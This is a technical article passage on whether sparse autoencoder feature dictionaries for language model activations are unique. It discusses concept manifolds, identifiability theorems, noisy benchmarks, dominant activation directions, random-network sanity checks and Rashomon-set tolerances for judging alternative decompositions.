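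A single score of how different two dictionaries are can miss the differences that matter to a finding. If ten features in a dictionary of 32,768 are rotated within their shared subspace, the new dictionary is 99.97% identical to the old one, and a search that requires a large overall difference would discard it as a near copy. But it is the relevant alternative for testing a finding about one of those ten features. Conversely, a dictionary that differs everywhere except near the French feature does not test a finding about French. Clusterings can have local ambiguity too, since a round cloud can be cut in half along any diameter. Alternative clustering mostly ignores this because it looks for a new grouping of the whole dataset, while a test of a finding needs alternatives that differ near the features in question.

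### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Some concepts don't seem to correspond to a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B sets of prompts that vary in one respect, such as the day of the week or the temperature, and looked at the activations in one layer. The activations for days lie along a circle, those for years along a helix and those for temperatures along a line. The researchers call such shapes manifolds, a word they admit is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

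Activations that lie on a perfect circle show why rival dictionaries are so easy to produce. Seven directions spaced equally around the circle explain 94% of the variance when only the direction nearest each activation is active, at the best strength. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all seven directions by any angle gives the same score with the same sparsity. After a rotation of half a step, each new feature takes half its inputs from one old feature and half from the next, so a "Wednesday" feature becomes one for late Wednesday and early Thursday. The cosine similarity between neighbouring old and new directions is still 0.90, which would pass as a match by most standards. Fourteen directions with one active at a time explain 98% of the variance, and three directions with two active at a time explain all of it. But if the activations bunch up at seven points,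 one arrangement of the seven directions fits better than the others.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can cover a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold and works as a coordinate system for it.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own patch, and the patches hardly overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features overlap in part, and no small group is enough.

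In five kinds of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of features needed to rebuild each manifold was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which puts real SAEs in the dilution group. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that track the last digit and fire every ten years, and others that track the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, describes one feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature line and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are fair, but someone who reads them separately would report two concepts where the network may have a single scale.

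The comparison between SAEs is the most useful result for testing a finding. Feature directions matched poorly across different designs, and feature strengths on random text matched only slightly better. But on inputs from one manifold, the SAEs' features together gave very similar coordinates. So "the days form a circle" may hold in two SAEs even if "feature 4,012 represents Wednesday" fails in the second. The evidence is strongest for concepts that the researchers chose in advance and varied with templates. They also found manifolds they had not chosen in advance, by grouping features that fire together or exclude each other, but they call this kind of recovery unreliable.

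### What interventions add

The differences so far make the borrowed method harder to apply, but this one helps. Later layers compute with the activations, so a researcher can change an activation and see how the output changes, as Deng and colleagues did with their French features.

Clusterings rarely have such a test. When an analyst groups a set of loan applications, the grouping has no further effect on them. *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, by Färber, Günnemann and colleagues, describes what researchers rely on instead. An internal score, such as compactness, favours algorithms that optimise it. Class labels may not correspond to natural groups, and researchers studying alternative clustering mostly resort to inspecting the results by hand.

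The advantage comes from the data, though, not from using features. Clusters of activations can also pass causal tests. Shafran and colleagues tested theirs on a benchmark that measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds, say, a place's continent, and change the model's answer by changing that part. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, their regions and local directions scored 85.7 for continents, against 71.7 for SAE features. Region centres alone did just as well for continents, but using only centres cut the score from 80 to 39 on a task about which multiple-choice option the model is pointing to. The region an activation falls in seems to determine the continent, but the choice of option depends on where the activation lies within the region.

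Interventions therefore give a measure of quality that explained variance can't, but two quite different decompositions can both give control over the same behaviour. A weak effect from a single feature may mean only that the concept lies on a curve and the push went in a straight line. Pushing an activation along one feature's direction then moves it off the curve, into a region that the network may never have used. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations step by step between the average positions for neighbouring days of the week, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly.

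### Closer relatives of the dictionary

K-means may be the wrong comparison, since other kinds of clustering already allow overlap, partial membership or a separate subspace for each cluster. The line between neural features and cluster memberships is certainly thin. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a TopK SAE with a deliberately small dictionary to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning, and calls the result "a subspace clustering method". If a dictionary has fewer features than the activation has dimensions, even orthogonal projection onto those features generally leaves a residual.

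Soft clustering is less like a dictionary than it looks, because its membership weights usually sum to one and so divide each point among clusters. In the toy layer, the two purely French inputs average (2, 0) and the two pure questions average (0, 2). Half of each mean gives (1, 1), but the French question lies at (2, 2) because it is both fully French and fully a question. The soft clustering therefore needs a third centre for the combination. With seven days and ten temperatures, it would need 70 centres, while a dictionary could use 17 directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove this more generally. When an activation is the sum of two concepts in perpendicular subspaces and the second is never zero, centres that closely cover the data can't also lie close to the first concept's own manifold, so each centre represents a combination of the two concepts.

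Subspace clustering comes closer to describing neural features because it gives each cluster its own directions, although the choice of basis within each subspace is ambiguous. In the standard model, however, each point still belongs to one subspace. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when an activation sums contributions from several manifolds, the whole point has no single label, so features should be grouped instead of inputs.

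The form of clustering most similar to a feature dictionary is the broader kind of subspace clustering, which looks for all clusters in all subspaces and lets one object belong to many of them. Several descriptions can then be true of the same point, which removes the main objection to k-means, although the clusters still don't add up to rebuild the point. This kind of clustering also shares the dictionary's hardest problem. Kriegel and Zimek list how to evaluate clusterings that overlap and refer to different levels of concept as an unresolved question, so that field has no ready-made measure of difference to borrow.

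## When the activations allow only one sparse dictionary

A search for an alternative dictionary may find nothing because the search was too weak or because no alternative exists. Dictionary learning theory addresses the second possibility by giving conditions under which any two dictionaries that fit sparse data well must be nearly the same.

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that interpretability researchers often mean that a method recovers the concepts the network really uses. Nobody can check that without already knowing the concepts. Their definition requires only that independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and feature strengths.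 A method that fails this weaker requirement also fails the stronger one.

### Unique strengths for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we know the dictionary *D* and want the feature strengths for each activation. They are unique if *D* satisfies the spark condition for *k* active features:

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } z, z' \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

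Two such lists of strengths differ in at most 2*k* places. The condition therefore holds when every 2*k* columns of *D* are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The toy dictionary of French, question and diagonal directions satisfies it for *k* = 1, because no two of them are parallel. It fails for *k* = 2, because the French question at (2, 2) can be written either as 2 times the French direction plus 2 times the question direction, or as 2.83 times the diagonal.

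*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that a dictionary with randomly drawn entries satisfies the condition with probability one if the activation has at least 2*k* dimensions. However, the condition doesn't rule out almost parallel columns, which are linearly independent but become interchangeable with a little noise. Checking whether a particular large dictionary satisfies the condition is also NP-hard.

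Coherence is a cheaper test. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, defines it as the largest overlap between two different columns, all of length 1:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i^\top d_j|$$

If μ is below 1/(2*k* − 1), the spark condition holds. But many directions in a limited space can't all stay far apart. With *n* directions in *m* dimensions, μ is at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$ (the Welch bound). For 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.0146, so coherence can certify at most 34 active features, even for a perfectly spread dictionary. A single pair of features with a cosine similarity of 0.71, as in the splitting example, reduces that to one. Shi and colleagues stress that this is a limit on the certificate. Strengths can still be unique when coherence is too high to prove it, and stronger properties can certify more active features.

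### The uniqueness theorem

Interpretability researchers don't know *D*. They have only the activations, and a rival dictionary can have different directions as well as different strengths. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that such a rival must nevertheless be close to the original under these assumptions:

- Each activation is $h_i = Dz_i + e_i$, with at most *k* non-zero strengths in $z_i$ and noise $e_i$ no longer than η.
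- The data include a suitable collection of active sets, each with *k* features. Every feature belongs to the same number *r* of these sets, and the sets that contain a given feature have only that feature in common.
- The columns of *D* in any two of these sets, taken together, are linearly independent.
- Each set supplies more than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ activations, and the strengths of any *k* of them are linearly independent.

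Now take any rival *D*′ with *n* columns and at most *k* active features per input, and suppose that its reconstructions satisfy $\|Dz_i - D'z'_i\| \leq \varepsilon$ for every activation. If ε is small enough, we can reorder and rescale the rival's columns so that

$$\|d_j - s_j\, d'_{\pi(j)}\| \leq C\varepsilon \qquad \text{for every feature } j$$

Here π is the reordering, $s_j$ is the rescaling, and *C* depends on *D* and the strengths but not on the rival dictionary. If *D* also satisfies the spark condition, the rival's strengths match too, again with an error roughly proportional to ε. If two dictionaries each fit the noisy activations to within η, their reconstructions differ by at most 2η, so ε = 2η.

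The proof works by counting. All activations with the same active set lie near one *k*-dimensional subspace. The rival has only $\binom{n}{k}$ possible active sets, so among more than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ of these activations, at least *k* must also share an active set in the rival. Those *k* activations span the subspace, so the rival has nearly the same one. The same argument applies to every active set that contains feature *j*, and the subspaces for these sets intersect in a single line, which is the direction of feature *j*.

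The theorem is strong because it restricts only the rival dictionary's size and sparsity. It also applies to somewhat larger rivals, since one with *n*′ columns must contain close matches for at least *n* − (*r* − 1)(*n*′ − *n*) of the original features. For example, if 4,096 features are arranged in a 64-by-64 grid and each row and each column is an active set, then *r* = 2. A rival with 5,000 features must then contain close matches for at least 3,192 of the original ones, but the guaranteed number falls to zero for a rival with 8,192.

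The grid example needs about 10^146 activations, far more than anyone could collect. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations, recovery became very likely with a small fraction of the required number. They have shown only that their conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary, so a dataset that violates them may still have a unique dictionary.

### Three rays and a circle

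The smallest useful example has activations of length 1 in a plane and a dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, with non-negative feature strengths. Suppose first that the activations are split equally among three rays and that the dictionary directions point along those rays. The dictionary then reconstructs each activation exactly with one active feature.

If we turn the dictionary by an angle θ of up to 60 degrees, the nearest direction captures cos θ of each activation's length and leaves sin²θ of the squared length unexplained. At 60 degrees, every activation lies midway between two directions, and 75% is unexplained. An exact fit then requires two active features, each with strength 1, which doubles the total strength.

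If the activations are instead spread evenly around the circle, each is at an angle θ of at most 60 degrees from the nearest direction. The unexplained share is the average of sin²θ over that range, about 29%, and turning the dictionary does not change it.

| Activations | Turn of the dictionary | Unexplained with one active feature | Active features for an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rays | 0° | 0% | 1 |
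| Three rays | 10° | 3% | 2 |
| Three rays | 60° | 75% | 2 |
| Even circle | any | 29% | 2 |

On the rays, the theorem's constant *C* is 1, and the guarantee holds for errors shorter than 0.5, which corresponds to turns of less than 30 degrees. Even here, the fit determines the dictionary only up to the quality tolerance. Accepting a loss of 3% as "equally good" means accepting every turn of up to 10 degrees. On the circle, no tolerance is strict enough to exclude any turn, and a turn of 60 degrees gives a substantially different dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each old direction and its nearest new ones.

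Real activations may well be a mixture. If a tenth of them lie on the rays and the rest are spread evenly, the 60-degree turn raises the unexplained share from 26% to 34%. A modest amount of sparse structure is then enough to favor one dictionary, even though most of the data fit both equally well.

The non-negativity rule also matters, because rotating the dictionary by 60 degrees makes each direction point opposite to one of the original directions. If negative strengths were allowed, the rotated dictionary would be the same as the original with its signs reversed.

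### Where to expect alternatives

The assumptions also show where a search for alternatives is most likely to succeed.

- Some features may always occur together. Suppose every activation in the toy layer contains both French and question, with strengths that vary independently between 1 and 2. Directions at 20 and 70 degrees then rebuild every activation exactly with two non-negative strengths, just as the axes at 0 and 90 degrees do.
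- Many features may share a low-dimensional subspace. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so seven day-of-the-week features in a plane violate the theorem's third assumption as soon as two active sets together contain three of them.
- Coherence may be high. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can stand in for each other at a cost of about 10% of the squared length.
- Too many features may be active at once. If 2*k* exceeds the number of dimensions, the spark condition fails outright. Current dictionaries usually stay below that limit, but groups of 2*k* columns can be nearly dependent long before they are exactly so.

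A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable strengths either. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same activation if all three features may be active. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The claim "this feature is active on French text" is about strengths, so showing that two dictionaries contain the same direction doesn't establish it.

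### What training finds

Even if only one dictionary fits best, a training run may not reach it. Schnass proves that for randomly generated sparse signals with up to the order of 1/μ² active features, the correct dictionary lies at or near a local optimum of a particular training criterion. A run that starts close enough can therefore find it, but the result does not rule out other optima farther away.

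Schnass also gives a case in which the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum. The true directions are perpendicular, and every signal contains exactly two of them with equal strength and random signs, but the training criterion counts only the best match for each signal. Tilting one direction slightly towards another doesn't lower any signal's score, because each affected signal still has a second, equally good match, and it improves the match for signals that contain both with the same sign. The tilted dictionary therefore scores higher than the correct one. For an SAE, nobody knows the right number of active features, so a wrong *k* could distort the directions in a similar way even on perfectly sparse data.

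Nelson and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement between training runs comes from the SAE itself. They generated noiseless activations with 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, conditions that strongly favour a unique dictionary. Two runs of a standard TopK SAE still produced very different dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 after matching. This was partly because the data contained negative strengths, which a TopK SAE can't represent. Allowing them raised the similarity to 0.94.

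The active features still overlapped by only 49% between runs. When the researchers kept those dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks features one at a time, the overlap rose to 91%. The one-step encoder had therefore failed to find feature strengths that the dictionary determined almost uniquely. The researchers then trained an SAE with a five-step encoder and a penalty on nearly dependent columns. Between runs, its dictionaries matched at 0.999 and its active features at 99.7%.

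On real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-step encoder had the opposite effect. It gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs (0.148, against 0.166 for TopK) but the least agreement between runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 and an overlap of 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the larger encoder. The results are equally consistent with real activations allowing many good dictionaries and a more flexible encoder being able to reach more of them.

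### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, whose features are correlated, and they recommend treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. They also describe a way to make the decomposition unique, by fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE while forcing the dictionary's directions to be orthogonal. But this alters the network, and a finding about the altered network may not hold for the original.

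Researchers can measure some of the assumptions directly. Nelson and colleagues relax the classical requirement so that it covers only combinations of features that occur in the data. For the union of any two observed active sets, they ask that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \leq \|Dz\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for all strengths *z* on those features. A δ of 0 would mean that the features involved are orthogonal, and a δ of 1 allows them to be dependent. In the three-ray example δ is 0.5 with one active feature and 1 with two. If δ is small, the active sets are varied enough and the reconstruction is accurate enough, Nelson and colleagues prove that any two such SAEs nearly agree in both directions and strengths.

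For the Pythia dictionaries, the estimated average squared departure from orthogonality was 0.18 for TopK and 0.11 with the paper's penalty. These averages don't give δ, which depends on the worst case. The guarantee also becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the errors on Pythia were well above zero. So the theorem shows which quantities to measure but does not yet certify a dictionary for a language model.

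A second doubt is whether the best dictionary would contain the network's own features even if it were unique. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimum of the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty must meet. For two features that are each sometimes off, one condition simplifies to

$$1 - \cos\theta_{12} \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} \;\text{ over the inputs where } z_1 = 0$$

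where $\theta_{12}$ is the angle between their directions and $\bar z_2$ is the second feature's average strength. In the toy layer the axes are perpendicular, so the left side is 1. On the two inputs without French, the question strength is 3 and 1, and its average over all five inputs is 1.2. The ratios are 2.5 and 0.83, so the condition holds.

It fails for hierarchies, such as Dorrell's example of a feature for dogs and one for labradors. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to zero and the two directions would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary must therefore split "dog" into separate breeds or make "dog" inactive on labradors, which is the absorption described earlier. If a network does represent dogs and labradors as separate, nested units, every well-trained SAE with this loss will misdescribe them in a similar way. The dictionaries would match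 even though the finding was an artefact, so a rival that shares all the first dictionary's constraints can't expose this kind of error.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 frequently active features, no pair violated it on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs did violate it when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code. On French text, a feature that normally responds to French loan words was active so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical feature was, which turned the pair into a hierarchy. An SAE can look optimal on one dataset and not on another, so anyone who claims that two decompositions are equally good has to specify the data. Passing the check doesn't show that the dictionary is the only good one, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

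Uniqueness also depends on the dictionary's size. The toy layer gained a diagonal feature once there was room for a third direction. Dorrell shows that, with enough room, an optimal dictionary assigns one direction to each ray of data. When the data form a cross with four arms, a dictionary with 30 available directions uses only four. But if activations combine many features in varying proportions, almost every activation lies on its own ray, and a larger dictionary can keep improving its score by adding combinations. A dictionary of 4,096 features can therefore be the unique optimum at its size even if the optimum at 100,000 is quite different.

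### Defining structure by its path through the layers

All these results treat one layer's activations as a fixed dataset. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose to use the network's computation as an additional constraint. They treat the layers as successive moments in time, choose a set of functions Ψ of the activation, and fit matrices *A* and *B* that predict the functions' values at the next layer:

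$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer ℓ and $u_\ell$ is what the attention mechanism brings in from other token positions. A change of basis *T* turns *A* into $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues avoid the basis ambiguity that affects feature directions. Dhor and Chen define spectral identifiability as the ability to recover these eigenvalues, up to order, from a finite sample. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $M^{-1/2}$ for *M* samples. The proof assumes that the chosen functions are closed under the network's computation, meaning that one layer turns any combination of them into another combination of the same functions.

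The SAE loss contains no such requirement, and Dhor and Chen conclude that the variation between SAE training runs is structural and that no tuning will remove it. This goes further than their proof, which shows only that their guarantee doesn't cover SAEs. Garfinkle and Hillar obtain uniqueness from sparsity alone, without reference to later layers. Dhor and Chen's evidence that SAEs are far from closed is also mixed. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that in at least 80% of settings, SAE features would be less closed than random directions, and random directions less closed than their own functions. This ordering held in 49% of them. The most frequently active SAE features had about twice the prediction error of Dhor and Chen's functions, but the SAE features with the highest variance had only 0.7 times the error of those functions.

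Results were better for the eigenvalues themselves, whose estimates from separate halves of the data converged on all three language models. The convergence exponent was −0.51 on Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the predicted −0.5, but only −0.29 on GPT-2 small.

However, eigenvalues cannot be interpreted as features. Dhor and Chen tested their components on a standard task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two named people receives something. Removing the eight most relevant components reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%, whereas removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%. The most relevant components also varied between samples. The subspaces spanned by the top 16 had a similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical. The eigenvalues may be a reproducible fingerprint of a model, but a finding such as "this feature represents French" depends on a particular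 component, and the method does not yet identify components reliably.

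## Setting the standards for equal quality and real difference

As the three-ray example showed, even perfectly sparse data determine a dictionary only to within the quality tolerance. The result of a search therefore depends on how much worse than the first dictionary the researcher allows an alternative to be, and on how much it must differ. Any search can be made to succeed or fail by loosening or tightening these standards enough.

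### Yardsticks for quality

Explained variance is the easiest measure of quality to compute, but it only allows a fair comparison between dictionaries with the same L0 and the same number of features. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 with 3,072 features, 64 of them active at a time, which left 14.9% of the variance unexplained (not counting one dominant direction, discussed below). Doubling the number of active features lowered this to 11.3%, and doubling the size of the dictionary lowered it to 13.1%. An alternative dictionary with more features, or more of them active at a time, can therefore explain as much variance while using its features less efficiently.

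Explained variance also gives equal weight to all errors of the same size, although the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. A more direct measure is how much the network's next-token prediction loss rises when the activation is replaced with its reconstruction during a run. Delisle and Tan call this increase the splice cost. For GPT-2 it was 0.08 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), on top of a loss of 3.96. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) divide this increase by the increase from replacing the activation with zeros, which puts different networks on a common scale.

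Neither number measures whether a person can understand the features. An interpretability score is meant to measure this. To compute it, one language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. Another model uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on new passages, and the score measures how well it does.

All these numbers are noisy, some of them badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in the SAEBench suite five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93*s* before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is 0.016 for the interpretability score, which averaged 0.839, but 0.083 for one test of targeted feature removal, nearly as large as that test's average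 score of 0.094.

Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that exceeded the noise. Four of those seven were reconstruction metrics, and none was the interpretability score.

Noise is a bigger problem here than when choosing the best SAE, because a noisy test makes unequal dictionaries look equal. Failing to find a significant difference is therefore not evidence of equal quality. Two dictionaries count as equally good only if the measured difference in quality, plus its margin of error, fits within the quality tolerance.

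### One direction can hide the rest

Many language models produce huge activation values at a few token positions, often including the first, and use them to control attention. These values create the dominant direction mentioned earlier, which holds about 70% of the variance or more in the middle layers of all ten models that Delisle and Tan examined. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share *U* splits into two parts:

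$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The unexplained share of everything else is therefore about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported unexplained share.

| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, rest | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
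| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 0.115 |

Judged by the total, the Gemma dictionary is over 100 times worse than the Qwen one. Outside the dominant direction it is clearly better.

The problem also affects comparisons within one model. To address it, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. On Qwen, this lowered the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the disruption from splicing the reconstruction into the network from 0.115 to 0.065. Total explained variance rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points on that total, the two dictionaries would count as equal, even though one disturbs the network nearly twice as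 much.

A dominant direction also makes it cheap to be different. Let *v* be the dominant direction and *u* any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, and take the two features

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

If both features have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their *u* parts cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. Another dictionary can do the same with a different perpendicular direction *u*′. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the cosine similarity between any feature of one pair and any feature of the other is only cos²θ, or 0.25 at 60 degrees. A TopK SAE's loss is the same for either pair as for a single feature along *v*, as long as two features can be active. With an L1 penalty, the single feature would have a lower loss, because the pair needs 1/cos θ times as much total strength.

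Such features also look important. At 60 degrees, removing one of the two produces as much squared error as removing both, because the *u* part of the remaining feature no longer cancels. In several models, these features filled the top of the importance ranking, and most of them did not recur in other training runs. A search that rewards difference will probably find these substitutions first, and we learn little from them about how the network represents French.

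Researchers should therefore measure both quality and difference with the dominant direction removed, or at least check whether there is one. The correction is negligible for some published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall unexplained share for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. For Qwen Scope the ratio was 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

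### Random networks are interpretable too

If interpretability scores measured what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained network
- the network as it was before training
- the trained network with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
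- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output)
- a control, in which the trained network received a fresh random vector in place of every token

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge which passages had the right tokens marked. Features from the random networks scored close to those from the trained one and far above the control, in both small and large models. Explained variance was also broadly similar.

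The features suggest that this happens because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "papers" or "trainers", and a feature for a single word is easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which did not happen in the random ones. Heap and colleagues measured this range separately. They argue that the average interpretability score hides the difference, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

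The interpretability score can also fail to separate good dictionaries from poor ones for the same network. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active features had clearly worse explained variance and prediction loss, but about the same interpretability scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the SAE and left the network unchanged. They gave the SAE random directions and required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, these nearly random SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing facts through features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

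The score also depends on the models that do the describing and judging. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a paper from EleutherAI, objects that the usual procedure mixes the quality of the explanation with that of the feature. Delisle and Tan scored the most important features of one Pythia-1.4B dictionary using two language models, one to describe and the other to judge, and then swapped their roles. The two arrangements gave scores of 0.55 and 0.67.

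Explained variance did better in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison. At an L0 of 160, it was 0.85 for a normal JumpReLU SAE, 0.79 for a nearly random one and 0.58 for one whose directions were completely fixed. The drop from 0.85 to 0.79 increases the unexplained share by 40%, from 15% to 21%.

SAEs that explain the same amount of variance can differ widely in how many of the right features they find. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered only 7 to 9%.

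It seems best to require that an alternative decomposition explain the same share of variance as the original and increase the network's loss by the same amount when its reconstruction replaces the network's activations. It also seems best to report interpretability scores without using them to accept or reject an alternative.

### How the tolerance determines the number of alternatives

Statisticians call the set of all models nearly as good as the best one the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines it as every model whose training loss is within a chosen amount of the lowest possible loss. If that amount is one percentage point of accuracy, as in an example from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), a classifier with 89%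 accuracy belongs to the set when the best has 90%.

For SAEs nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so it's easier to measure from the dictionary behind the finding. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the set relative to a chosen reference model in the same way. With *D* for the first dictionary, *L* for the loss and τ for the quality tolerance, the set is

$$R(\tau) = \{D' : L(D') \leq L(D) + \tau\}$$

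where every *D*′ has the same size and L0 as *D*. Alternative dictionaries are the members of this set that also differ enough from *D*.

The set grows very quickly with τ. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, use this to describe the near-best settings for the last layer of an image classifier. If $w^*$ holds the best weights and *H* the second derivatives of the loss there, the near-best weights fill an ellipsoid:

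$$(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*) \leq 2\tau$$

Its width grows with the square root of the tolerance τ, so with *p* weights its volume grows as $\tau^{p/2}$. For 100 weights, doubling τ multiplies the volume by 2⁵⁰, about a thousand trillion.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds similar growth for yes-or-no classification. For a large number *N* of records, the size of the set approaches $B(\tau)^N$, where *B* rises with the tolerance to a maximum of 2. If a slightly looser tolerance raises *B* from 1.01 to 1.02, the size for 10,000 records grows from about 10⁴³ to 10⁸⁶.

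Most of these models may be trivial variations on each other, so a large set doesn't guarantee a real alternative. But the ellipsoid covers only the neighbourhood of one minimum, and Semenova and colleagues point out that a Rashomon set can include models from several. They also suggest a quick check. If many different methods perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set may be large.

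Donnelly and colleagues can use their ellipsoid to check whether any near-best classifier works without a particular component (a "prototype", which detects one part of an image). If the ellipsoid contains no such classifier, the component is essential within the tolerance. In one case they could remove a component, but only by roughly doubling the weight of a quite different one. A test like this would be very useful for features. However, they had to freeze the rest of the network to make the calculation feasible, and they consider the full Rashomon set intractable. For a whole SAE, researchers can only sample the set by searching.

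The ellipsoid is also much wider in some directions than in others. Suppose the feature strengths stay fixed and each direction $d_j$ is already the best one for them. Moving $d_j$ by a vector δ then raises the average squared error by

$$\|\delta\|^2 \cdot \text{average of } z_j^2$$

so a feature that is rarely active can change completely at almost no cost. Take a dictionary with 64 active features per token, all about equally strong and nearly perpendicular. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 accounts for roughly 1/640,000 of the variance. A tolerance of 0.1% of the variance would allow a rival to drop 640 such features altogether.

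An overall tolerance isn't enough for a finding about a rare feature. If 2% of the tokens are French, a rival decomposition can double the unexplained share on French text from 15% to 30% while raising the overall unexplained share by only 0.3 percentage points. The rival should also have to meet the quality standard on French text alone.

The results above suggest a rough range for the tolerance. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across five GPT-2 SAEs with different random starts, so a tolerance below that would exclude ordinary reruns. A tolerance of six points would have admitted Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random dictionary. About half a point is easy to measure and well below six, but the choice is still a judgement, so it's safer to report results for several values.

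### Measuring how different two dictionaries are

The simplest measure looks up each feature's closest match in the other dictionary:

$$c_j = \max_l \; d_j^\top d'_l \qquad (\text{with all directions of length 1})$$

Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if $c_j$ is at least 0.7. Other researchers average $c_j$ over all features. Several features may have the same match, so when the punctuation feature from the earlier example splits into three, all three narrower features count as shared. The result can also depend on which dictionary comes first, so it's worth computing it both ways.

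One-to-one matching removes the double counting. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing of features with the highest total similarity, and only one of the three punctuation features can then have the old one as its partner. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn this into a single score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(j,\,l)} |d_j^\top d'_l|$$

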